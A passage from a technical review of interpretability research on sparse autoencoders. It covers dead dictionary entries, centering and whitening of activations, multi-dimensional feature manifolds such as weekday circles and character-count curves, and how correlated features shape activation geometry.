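They normalised each activation before computing γ, because a few very long activations can inflate ‖σ‖ and make γ look small, even though an activation's length doesn't affect which entries have the largest values on it. Without normalisation, γ and the share of dead entries had a correlation of −0.61 across the layers of one image model. The ReLU formula overestimates the number of dead entries in some layers, because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest value of the varying term was typically 8 standard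 deviations rather than 4.3, enough to activate entries that the formula counts as dead.

Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead entries for every language model they tried. For many protein and image models, most entries stayed dead even with the best settings. The share of dead entries also differed greatly between layers of the same model, from over 80% in ESM3's early layers to under 20% in later ones. They don't know why it varies so much.

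Only 87 of the 454 layers came from language models, all of them small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Ethayarajh found a mean cosine of 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.2. At that γ, the formula predicts that only about one entry in 4,000 is dead by ReLU.

### Starting from the mean

An SAE could solve the problem during training by learning b = μ, which removes the constant term. In experiments with artificial data, b came within about 1% of the mean μ in 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 30 or more, b had moved only 50–70% of the way to the mean after two million steps. One reason is that entries that are already active quickly learn to reproduce the mean, which removes most of the error that would have moved b.

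A common remedy for dead entries is an extra loss term that trains them to reconstruct the SAE's reconstruction error. This helps at moderate values of γ, but it provides no gradient to entries whose values are always negative.

Setting b to the mean before training works much better. It reduced the share of entries that were dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. With this centering, an SAE with 2,048 entries captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts in ESM3, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE with 8,192 entries.

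The ordinary mean is a poor choice for centering when a few tokens have massive activations. In one layer of ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style model, 55% of entries were dead without centering and 89% after subtracting the mean. When Simon and colleagues instead subtracted the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, no entries were dead.

In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 73% of entries were still dead at the start even after centering. Four of its 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance. After centering, the variance of an entry's value depends on how well w lines up with these directions. For random entries, the relative spread of this variance is about √(2/PR), where PR is the participation ratio. At a participation ratio of 200, the spread is 10%, so no entry has much advantage over the others. At 4, it is about 70%. The entries'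 values also depend on the same few signals, so a weak entry tends to peak on the same inputs as a stronger one and never outranks it.

By the TopK reasoning above, an entry needs at least t/C, or 57%, of the typical standard deviation to enter the top k even once. This is about a third of the typical variance, and almost no random entry has a variance below that when the participation ratio is 100. So the low participation ratios of many language models should not by themselves cause many dead entries.

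### Attention outputs have lower rank

Wang and colleagues found many dead entries in sparse autoencoders trained on a language model, mostly in those trained on activations outside the residual stream. The outputs that attention blocks add to the residual stream had an effective rank of about 60% of the model's width, compared with about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream itself.

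The value of 90% can be consistent with the low participation ratios in other studies because Wang and colleagues calculate effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives directions with little variance much more weight. In the cloud described earlier, where one direction holds half the variance and 999 others share the rest, this raises the effective rank from 63 to 927 out of a possible 1,000, although the participation ratio is only 4.

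They trace part of the low rank to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs. This matrix shrinks some directions much more than others, and different heads may also write to overlapping subspaces. One exception to the pattern is Qwen3-4B, where the residual stream had a lower effective rank (990) than the attention outputs (1,122).

Wang and colleagues tested which directions Llama-3.1-8B uses by keeping only the highest-variance principal directions at one site in a middle layer. Deleting everything at that site raises the prediction loss, and they measured how much of this increase the kept directions prevented. Preventing 99% of it took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs but 96.9% for the residual stream. The model evidently depends on many low-variance directions in its residual stream, as superposition in a long tail of weak directions would require.

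They also trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries on three layers of the same model:

| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead with k = 32 | Dead with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
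| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Of the two sites, the one with lower rank has more dead entries, but rank can't be the whole explanation. With k = 32, the residual stream SAEs at layers 15 and 23 had very different shares of dead entries, even though the ranks were almost identical. Wang and colleagues describe the causal mechanism as unresolved.

To reduce the number of dead entries, they start the dictionary in the part of the space where the activations vary most, by projecting every random initial direction onto the top 768 principal directions before training. For attention outputs at layer 15, with k = 50, this reduced the number of dead entries from 16,144 to 4 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. With a million entries, they reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%, but only by also using an optimizer that does not update inactive entries.

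This success doesn't prove that low rank was the cause. Their SAEs start with zero biases, so a large mean could kill entries in the way Simon and colleagues describe. Projecting the directions onto a subspace also removes their overlap with any part of the mean outside that subspace. A comparison with centered activations would help separate the two explanations.

### Whitening before training

Whitening goes further than centering by giving every principal direction the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They transformed each activation by

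y = D^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

where the columns of U are the principal directions and D contains their variances. The SAE encodes and rebuilds y. They then reversed the transformation and measured the reconstruction error on the original scale. Higher scores are better in all the rows below.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
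| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Classifying text from one entry | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class without harming others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single entries better at classifying text but made reconstruction worse. The last measure rose by 372% for ReLU SAEs, but it started very low and remained below the level for TopK SAEs without whitening. For TopK SAEs, the changes in the last two measures were not statistically significant.

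These results suggest that an SAE trained on raw activations neglects some useful information in low-variance directions. Whitening also subtracts the mean, but this probably isn't the main cause in Pythia, where Simon and colleagues found that centering made little difference. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the loss in reconstruction may come from using entries for directions that contain mostly noise, so better classification doesn't mean that every low-variance direction carries a feature.

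### Entries that are active on many tokens

Most SAE entries are active on few tokens, but some are active on 10–50% of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several in GPT-2. The two most frequently active entries respond to position: one is active more often later in the text, and the other more often earlier. Many of the frequently active entries have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The paper tentatively attributes these pairs to a failure of optimization.

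Later evidence suggests that the frequently active entries reflect something real in the activations. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) took an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its frequently active entries from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer frequently active entries than the original. Removing a subspace based on the same number of rarer entries didn't have this effect, so the frequent entries are not simply a by-product of training.

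The opposite pairs arise because strengths in a ReLU or TopK SAE can't be negative, so representing a quantity that often falls on both sides of its average takes two entries, one for each side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that an optimal SAE uses one entry for a variable that is zero more than half of the time and two opposite entries for a denser one. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths, so the number of entries depends partly on the SAE's design, even for the same activations.

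Entries that are often active could also contribute to the uneven variances that lower the participation ratio. If two entries activate at the same strength, one that is active on 40% of tokens adds about 240 times as much variance as one that is active on one token in a thousand.

The directions in a dictionary could provide a further test. If features are independent, the covariance of the activations is the sum of vᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and vᵢ is the variance of its strength. One can compare the spectrum of this sum with that of the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ, which weights every entry equally. If the second spectrum is much flatter, the directions are well spread and the unevenness comes from differences in strength and frequency. If both are equally steep, the directions are crowded into part of the space. The comparison should leave out dead entries, because their directions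 are still random and would make the dictionary look more evenly spread than it is. The subspace initialization of Wang and colleagues could have the opposite effect, because every direction starts in the same 768 dimensions.

### An entropy-based count of features

Simply counting the active entries gives one that appears once in a million tokens the same weight as one that appears constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that takes use into account. For entry i, let pᵢ be its total strength over all tokens, divided by the total for all entries. Then

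F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This is the formula for effective rank with total strengths in place of variances. F is n when all n entries are used equally and close to 1 when one entry accounts for nearly all the total strength. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of dimensions and interpret a result above 1 as superposition.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions. The values they obtained through an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the toy models' weights. In an early feedforward layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE entries were active, but F was 5,600, about 11 times the layer's width of 512. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 for this layer, or 20 times the width.)

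The result depends on how the SAE is trained. In a small network trained on an artificial task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE split features into finer parts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values only between networks analysed with the same settings.

F can be stable and exceed the number of dimensions even without superposition. Suppose a model has 16 perpendicular features in a 16-dimensional space, and each feature is always either +1 or −1. An SAE that allows 16 active entries at a time can reconstruct every activation exactly with a dictionary of 16 entries. An SAE that allows only one active entry can also reconstruct them exactly, using 65,536 entries, one for each combination of feature values. If the combinations are equally common, F is 65,536 for this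 second SAE, although no two of the model's features overlap.

### Entries in the dictionary and features in the model

A large dictionary can also stay fully in use when there are no features to find. Suppose the activations were normally distributed with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, so that no direction was special. An SAE with 32,768 evenly spread directions would use all of them about equally often, because having more directions makes it easier to find a few that fit a given activation. With 50 active entries, it would explain only about 12% of the variance, compared with about 68% for the attention-output SAE that Wang and colleagues trained with k = 50.

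The quality of a sparse reconstruction is better evidence than the size of the dictionary, but uneven variance makes that quality harder to interpret. If a few directions hold most of the variance, a sparse autoencoder can explain much of it without finding any real features. A fairer control would be a sparse autoencoder trained on normally distributed points with the same covariance as the activations.

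An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. In a small experiment, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs with 128 entries on a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. The SAE with 13 active entries had the lowest reconstruction error but found only 11% of the features. The SAE with four active entries found all 22, although its error was about 34 times as high.

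SAEs can also miss features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an opposite pair like those in the toy model. When both features are active, at strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE finds one at 0.2 and the other at 0. The paper shows that exact recovery is possible when features are extremely sparse, but not in general. Features active on 10–50% of tokens don't meet that condition.

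The number of dictionary entries, even live ones, is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features in the model. It depends on the dictionary size researchers choose, how many entries they allow to be active, and whether they subtract the mean. SAEs do provide reasonable evidence that activations contain sparse structure, and the residual stream's dependence on low-variance directions means that many features could lie there.

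## Features that occupy several dimensions (2024 onward)

When several SAE entries respond to the same property, the SAE may have split a single feature, or the property may vary in several directions. If many properties vary in several directions, an activation could be a sum of a few low-dimensional pieces, such as one for the day of the week and another for the position in a line of text. Only a few pieces could change near any one activation, but the pieces that occur across all texts could together span the whole space. The intrinsic dimension could then be low even if the model has many features.

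### Features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can divide its values into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)
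- the values form two groups that never occur together, and b is zero throughout one of them

The latitude and longitude of places might separate in the first way, and breeds of dog, each with its own axis, might separate in the second. Points spread evenly around a circle cannot be separated in either way, because one coordinate determines the other up to its sign however we rotate the axes, and a straight line meets the circle at no more than two points.

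Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure the smallest mutual information between the parts under any rotation and the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. For weekdays in GPT-2, these scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%, which made the feature harder to split than most candidates. By the strict definition, seven isolated points are always reducible, because a line passes through any two of them. It therefore matters whether a model also uses the positions between them. In Mistral 7B, activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" did lie further towards Tuesday.

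Their version of the superposition hypothesis replaces each feature's direction with a small subspace:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Here fᵢ is the short list of values of feature i, and the columns of Vᵢ span its subspace. Different subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and there are still far more features than dimensions. The features are linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace, which can have more than one dimension.

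### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE entries with similar directions. An SAE that can use only a few entries at a time tends to cover a plane with many overlapping directions, so a group of similar entries may indicate one feature with several dimensions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from only that group's entries and examined the principal components of the result.

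In GPT-2, days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third components because the first mostly reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 entries by how hard they were to split, the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

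They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has such circles too but can't calculate with them. It answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

For the intervention, they trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components of the day's activation to a point on a circle:

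day α → (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They moved this point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model had copied the day to the last token. When they tried positions throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

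These results show that the plane contains enough information to determine the answer. The probe's fit is weaker evidence that the days form a circle in calendar order, because seven average activations vary in at most six directions. If the five components differ only by day, a linear probe can therefore capture about five-sixths of the variance of any arrangement of the days, in any order. The plane found from the SAE entries is better evidence because it was identified without any information about the calendar. Intervening on that plane at layer 8 of Mistral made the new answer's score 2.01 higher than the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained at that layer. At layer 6, the SAE plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the layer 8 probe had almost no effect.

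### Why the curves bend

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that Mistral's loops for days and months also bend up and down in a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots had not shown.

When a model represents a quantity along a curve instead of a straight line, later layers can read more functions of it easily. A later layer reads an activation by taking weighted sums, and along a straight line a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily. A unit that detects the 1940s needs a sum that is high in the middle of the century and low at both ends, which requires a curve. If every polynomial in a quantity z up to degree p must be readable this way, and the vectors must have length 1, the curve needs up to p + 2 dimensions, even though z is a single number.

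Modell and colleagues also worked out when distances along such a curve match distances between the values it represents. Suppose that for nearby values the cosine between their vectors is g(D²), where D is the distance between the values, g(0) = 1 and g decreases. For vectors of length 1,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2g(D²) ≈ −2g′(0) · D²

Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in value, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for whole paths.

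In GPT-2, the years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the distances correlated at 0.99. They chose this scale after a uniform one had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Their other main examples, colours and dates, come from a text-embedding model, so they don't show how a language model's residual stream is arranged.

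### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, gives the most detailed example of a feature manifold. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how many more it can hold, and whether the next word will fit.

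A linear probe can predict the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the count has a single direction. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. (Averaging removes nearly everything else, so this percentage doesn't indicate how much of the activations' total variance the curve accounts for.)

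Removing these directions from one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average with another's, within the six dimensions alone, changed whether the model predicted a break.

The curve lets attention compare the count with the line width. For points at angles θ and φ on a unit circle, the dot product is cos(θ − φ), which is highest when the angles are equal. If the model stored both values as positions along a line, the dot product would be the product of the two positions, which doesn't peak where they match. In Claude, some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so they attend most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

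The extra dimensions also keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Placing 150 counts along a single line would require either very long activation vectors for the highest counts or very small gaps between counts.

### Ringing and interference

Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the gap between counts grows, the cosine similarity of their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and show that it arises when many vectors have to fit in few dimensions.

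In their simplified model, the counts go round a circle, and each vector should be similar only to its neighbours. With 150 dimensions, this is easy to arrange. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves around the circle. If all five dimensions have equal weight, the cosine between points separated by an angle θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This falls from 1 at zero separation to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. The curve is a short version of the winding curve with a high participation ratio and an intrinsic dimension of 1.

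Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary entries for the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Two are usually active at once. The model might give the entries perpendicular directions if it had enough dimensions, but ten directions in six dimensions have to overlap. The overlaps between distant entries are interference in the superposition account and ringing in the geometric one.

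### One feature or many

The character count can be described as one curve in six dimensions, ten dictionary entries or 150 separate counts. It is an example of superposition if we count ten or 150 features, because they share only six dimensions, but it looks like the opposite if we count the curve as one feature that takes up all six.

Both descriptions have the same number of local degrees of freedom. Suppose the model's activation is a point on the curve multiplied by a strength, so two numbers specify it. Where two dictionary entries are active, their coefficients are also two numbers. The ratio of the coefficients gives the position on the curve, and their overall size gives the strength. We therefore can't use an estimate of intrinsic dimension to decide which description is right.

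The choice does affect what people can easily understand. Gurnee and colleagues first found the mechanism through dictionary entries, which don't require knowing in advance what to look for. Describing it as a curve then replaced many small interactions with a few rotations. But this second step took researchers a lot of time and is hard to repeat for concepts without an obvious scale.

### What superposition leaves unexplained

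Superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but its simplest form doesn't explain which ones do. It treats overlap as an unwanted result of limited space, so any arrangement with equally little interference should be equally good. Swapping the directions for Tuesday and Friday would leave the total interference about the same, but the directions would no longer follow the order of the week.

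The order matters because models compute with it. If the same features were active at the same times and had random, nearly perpendicular directions, they could store the same information, but the rotations that Claude uses to compare a character count with a line width would no longer work. A list of features is therefore an incomplete explanation of an activation space, even if it accounts for every activation.

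One reply is that superposition never required random directions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues already placed features that occur together close to one another. This explains the geometry only if the correlations come from a source other than the geometry itself, such as how often words occur together in text. The cosines between all pairs of feature directions determine their arrangement up to a rotation, so taking those cosines as given restates the geometry without explaining it.

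Another reply is that ordered shapes may be rare. Researchers knew the order of the weekdays and had already seen circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, so they were likely to look for circles and recognise them. In other cases, the exact arrangement might matter little.

The hypothesis of Engels and colleagues retains superposition between features and allows any structure within each one, so it is compatible with the circles but doesn't predict them. The simplified model of ringing derives a shape from the number of dimensions and the required similarities, but someone still has to specify those similarities.

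### How SAEs divide up a curve

Curved features could also explain why larger SAEs keep improving without necessarily finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a fixed supply of N entries to divide between features. If feature i is active with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ entries, training minimises

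Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to N

Here Lᵢ is the loss on feature i. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one entry, so a larger SAE can use its additional entries for rarer features. When a feature lies on a curve, each extra entry may reduce its error slightly, and if the feature is common, this can lower the total loss more than using the entry for a rare feature.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as L(n) ∝ n^−β when the SAE gives it n entries. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of entries. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and most new entries go to features the SAE has already found. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

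Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, adding entries beyond about two per dimension stopped helping.

A likely reason is that an SAE entry has a fixed threshold. An entry that activates when w · x exceeds 0.9 responds to points within 26° of w at strength 1 and within 63° at strength 2, but to no points at strength 0.5. An entry with a fixed threshold therefore can't pick out the same short section of a curve at every strength.

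Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real models. They suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, because the frequencies of entries in two SAEs for Gemma 2 fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, and the SAEs would keep finding new features. They also found few live entries with nearly identical directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The curve for Claude's character count used only ten of the ten million entries in its dictionary.

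### SAEs built from subspaces

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) changed the SAE so that it can represent a feature with several dimensions as one unit. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few active features plus noise, that each feature has its own small subspace, and that different subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

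They prove that a standard SAE has to split such a feature if it can use fewer entries at once than the feature has dimensions. For a feature with m dimensions and k active entries, the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((m − k)/k)

With six dimensions and two active entries, halving the error takes about four times as many directions.

Even when enough entries can be active, a penalty on the sum of strengths encourages splitting. Representing a vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions takes a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a separate entry for that vector takes a strength of only 1. This agrees with the experiments on spheres, but the proof assumes that the SAE uses the best strengths for each input. A real SAE with fixed thresholds may be unable to use the extra entries.

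The subspace-aware SAE organises its entries into groups, keeps the groups with the largest total activity and sets the others to zero. Every entry in an active group can be nonzero, because the limit applies to the number of groups. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained one on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 4,096 groups of six entries and 20 active groups per token. They compared it with three types of standard SAE that had the same total number of entries, with about 120 active at a time. The middle column below gives the best standard SAE result in each row, so its values don't all come from the same type. Absorption occurs when an entry stays inactive even though its feature is present, because other entries represent the feature instead.

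| Measure | Best standard SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption in ten families of concepts (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying a member of a family, such as Tuesday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

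The fourth row is a fairly direct test, because each SAE could use at most six entries per family. The third row compares whole groups with single entries, which favours the groups. With groups of two instead of six, absorption in the families was 43.4%, close to that of the best standard SAE. Only the subspace-aware SAE received normalised activations, so some of the differences may come from the inputs.

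In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of the group that best detected months lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% in prompts that called for one. Removing a random subspace had no measurable effect. The group is evidently important, but the model also holds information about months elsewhere.

### Low-dimensional structure in raw activations

SAEs can impose their own structure on activations, so Dalili and Mahdavi also examined GPT-2's activations directly. Fourteen principal components explained 90% of the variance on prompts about time, and 33 did on prompts about places. These numbers are low for a 768-dimensional space, but a small set of similar prompts would give low numbers in almost any model.

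In their other test, they sorted 120,000 activations from ordinary web text into 256 clusters and found the top 16 principal directions of each cluster. They then rebuilt new activations from up to 16 of these local subspaces, or at most 256 directions in total. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the top 256 principal directions of the full set of activations.

The improvement could occur without any low-dimensional features, because the local method can choose different directions for each activation. If points are normally distributed with equal variance in all 768 dimensions, 256 fixed directions capture a third of the variance, while choosing the best 16 of 256 random subspaces for each point would capture roughly 45%. Repeating the test on normally distributed points with the same covariance as GPT-2's activations would show how much of the improvement comes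 from real structure.

### How far this reconciles the measurements

These studies give evidence that language models represent about eight quantities along curves or loops in the residual stream: weekdays, months, years, ages and four kinds of character count. If each took up six dimensions, they would need 48 of the thousands available. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more. There may be few to find, their method may miss some, or people may fail to recognise shapes with more than two dimensions.

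Sparsity can explain why activations could have few local degrees of freedom, even without curved features. With 20 active features, there are at most 20 degrees of freedom if each feature has one direction, and at most 40 if each can vary in both strength and position along a curve. Curvature instead explains why many dictionary entries can share a few dimensions.

Curves also do not necessarily lower the dimension estimates that researchers get from nearest neighbours. The invented cloud has 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. If we replace every feature with a circle of radius 1, two activations still usually have no active feature in common, so the distances between them hardly change and the estimate stays near 90. Curves could lower it substantially only if they were active on most tokens and held much of the variance. Position in a line might be active on most tokens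 in wrapped text, but weekdays and months are not.

One way to test this would be to remove the subspaces that contain known curves from a model's activations and estimate the intrinsic dimension again. If the estimate hardly changed, those curves would not be the reason it was low.

A broader test would compare activations that have the same active features. If activations are sums of a few low-dimensional pieces, then apart from noise, the number of directions in which these activations vary should be no greater than the sum of the active features' dimensions. If they varied in many more directions, and the extra variation affected the model's predictions, that would count against the hypothesis. The test would need estimates of the features' dimensions from a source other than the groups in a subspace-aware SAE, which can overstate them. In a test with artificial data, groups that matched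 one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 4.2.

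## Correlated features as an explanation of low-rank structure (2026)

The invented cloud of 10,000 features had a participation ratio close to its maximum partly because its features occurred independently. In real text, features are correlated. For example, a paragraph that mentions Lennon is more likely than most to mention McCartney. If a model gives related features similar directions, its activations will vary mostly along the directions those features share, and the participation ratio can be low even with many features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlap can help a network recover the features, whereas earlier work mostly treated it as noise.

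### Linear and non-linear superposition

Their definitions depend on how well a decoder can recover a feature's strength f from the activation. If the decoder's estimate is f̂, then

R² = 1 − (average of (f − f̂)²) / (variance of f)

A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and some decoder recovers every feature with an R² above a chosen threshold. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. A feature is in linear superposition if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, plus a constant, is enough to recover it, and in non-linear superposition if recovering it requires a non-linear step such as a ReLU.

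By this definition, two features at an angle of 80° in a plane are in superposition, although the plane has room for two orthogonal features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses the same definition but adds a measure called the packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover. If the packing degree is above 1, the decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions.

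### How overlap can reinforce a signal

Prieto and colleagues use the toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, which reads each feature along the same direction that represents it. Before the ReLU, its estimate of feature i is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ, summing over j ≠ i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If wᵢ has length 1, the signal alone gives the right answer, so interference can only add error. If wᵢ is shorter, the signal alone is too small, and interference can make up the difference.

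Suppose a network has to record whether a text is about cricket, about baseball, or about any bat-and-ball game. If those are the only two such games and no text covers both, the third feature is the sum of the first two. Two dimensions are then enough. Give each feature a direction with squared length 2/3, with cricket and baseball 120° apart and the general feature halfway between them. The dot product is −1/3 between cricket and baseball, and 1/3 between either game and the general feature. For a text about baseball, the estimates are:

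- baseball: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1
- bat-and-ball game: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1
- cricket: −1/3 + 1/3 = 0

Interference supplies the missing third for the active features and cancels for the inactive one, so the network doesn't need a ReLU.

The same thing happens whenever the covariance matrix of the features has a rank no greater than the number of dimensions m. Without a ReLU, the best network makes WᵀW the projection onto the top m principal directions of the features. If the features vary only along those directions, the projection leaves them unchanged and every estimate is exact. Measuring each strength from its average and setting the estimate equal to fᵢ gives

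interference on feature i = (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

which is exactly what the signal lacks.

This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths |wᵢ|² are the diagonal entries of the projection, and they add up to m. If a network relies on a ReLU to filter out interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 with the projection and about 10,000 with the ReLU. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of squared weights, therefore favours sharing.

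The covariance of real data is only approximately low-rank, so the projection loses the variance outside the top m directions. Weight decay may therefore make the weights smaller but the network less accurate. A rare word that occurs independently of others adds little variance, so the projection mostly discards it. The network can keep such a word only by giving it a longer vector and filtering out the interference.

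If WᵀW is this projection, the covariance of the activations has the same top m eigenvalues as the covariance of the features. A low participation ratio in the activations would then come from the text. But if the feature covariance has rank r, r numbers determine the strengths of all the features, just as cricket and baseball determine the general feature. The model has only r independent quantities to store, even though it has many features.

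### Twelve artificial months

In their simplest experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 binary features, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a month and switched each feature on with a probability that fell with its distance from that month. They then trained networks of different widths, with and without a ReLU.

The networks without a ReLU projected the features onto their top principal directions, which arranged them in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU networks did the same. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

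The circle is a compromise the network makes when it has too few dimensions, because the covariance of these features is not low-rank. The network can't predict exactly which months near the chosen one are on. With the paper's listed default settings, the best two directions capture only about 65% of the variance, and the best five about 80%. The features therefore share directions, but the network loses part of each feature. Once it had one dimension for every two features, the network stopped using the circle.

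### Ten thousand words

To get more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1.6 million training samples. Each word is a feature, so they know the true features and can read their directions from the weights.

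With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters in a two-dimensional map of the directions. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own area. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared lengths. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters, but such maps can exaggerate clusters, and the paper does not measure how strong they are.

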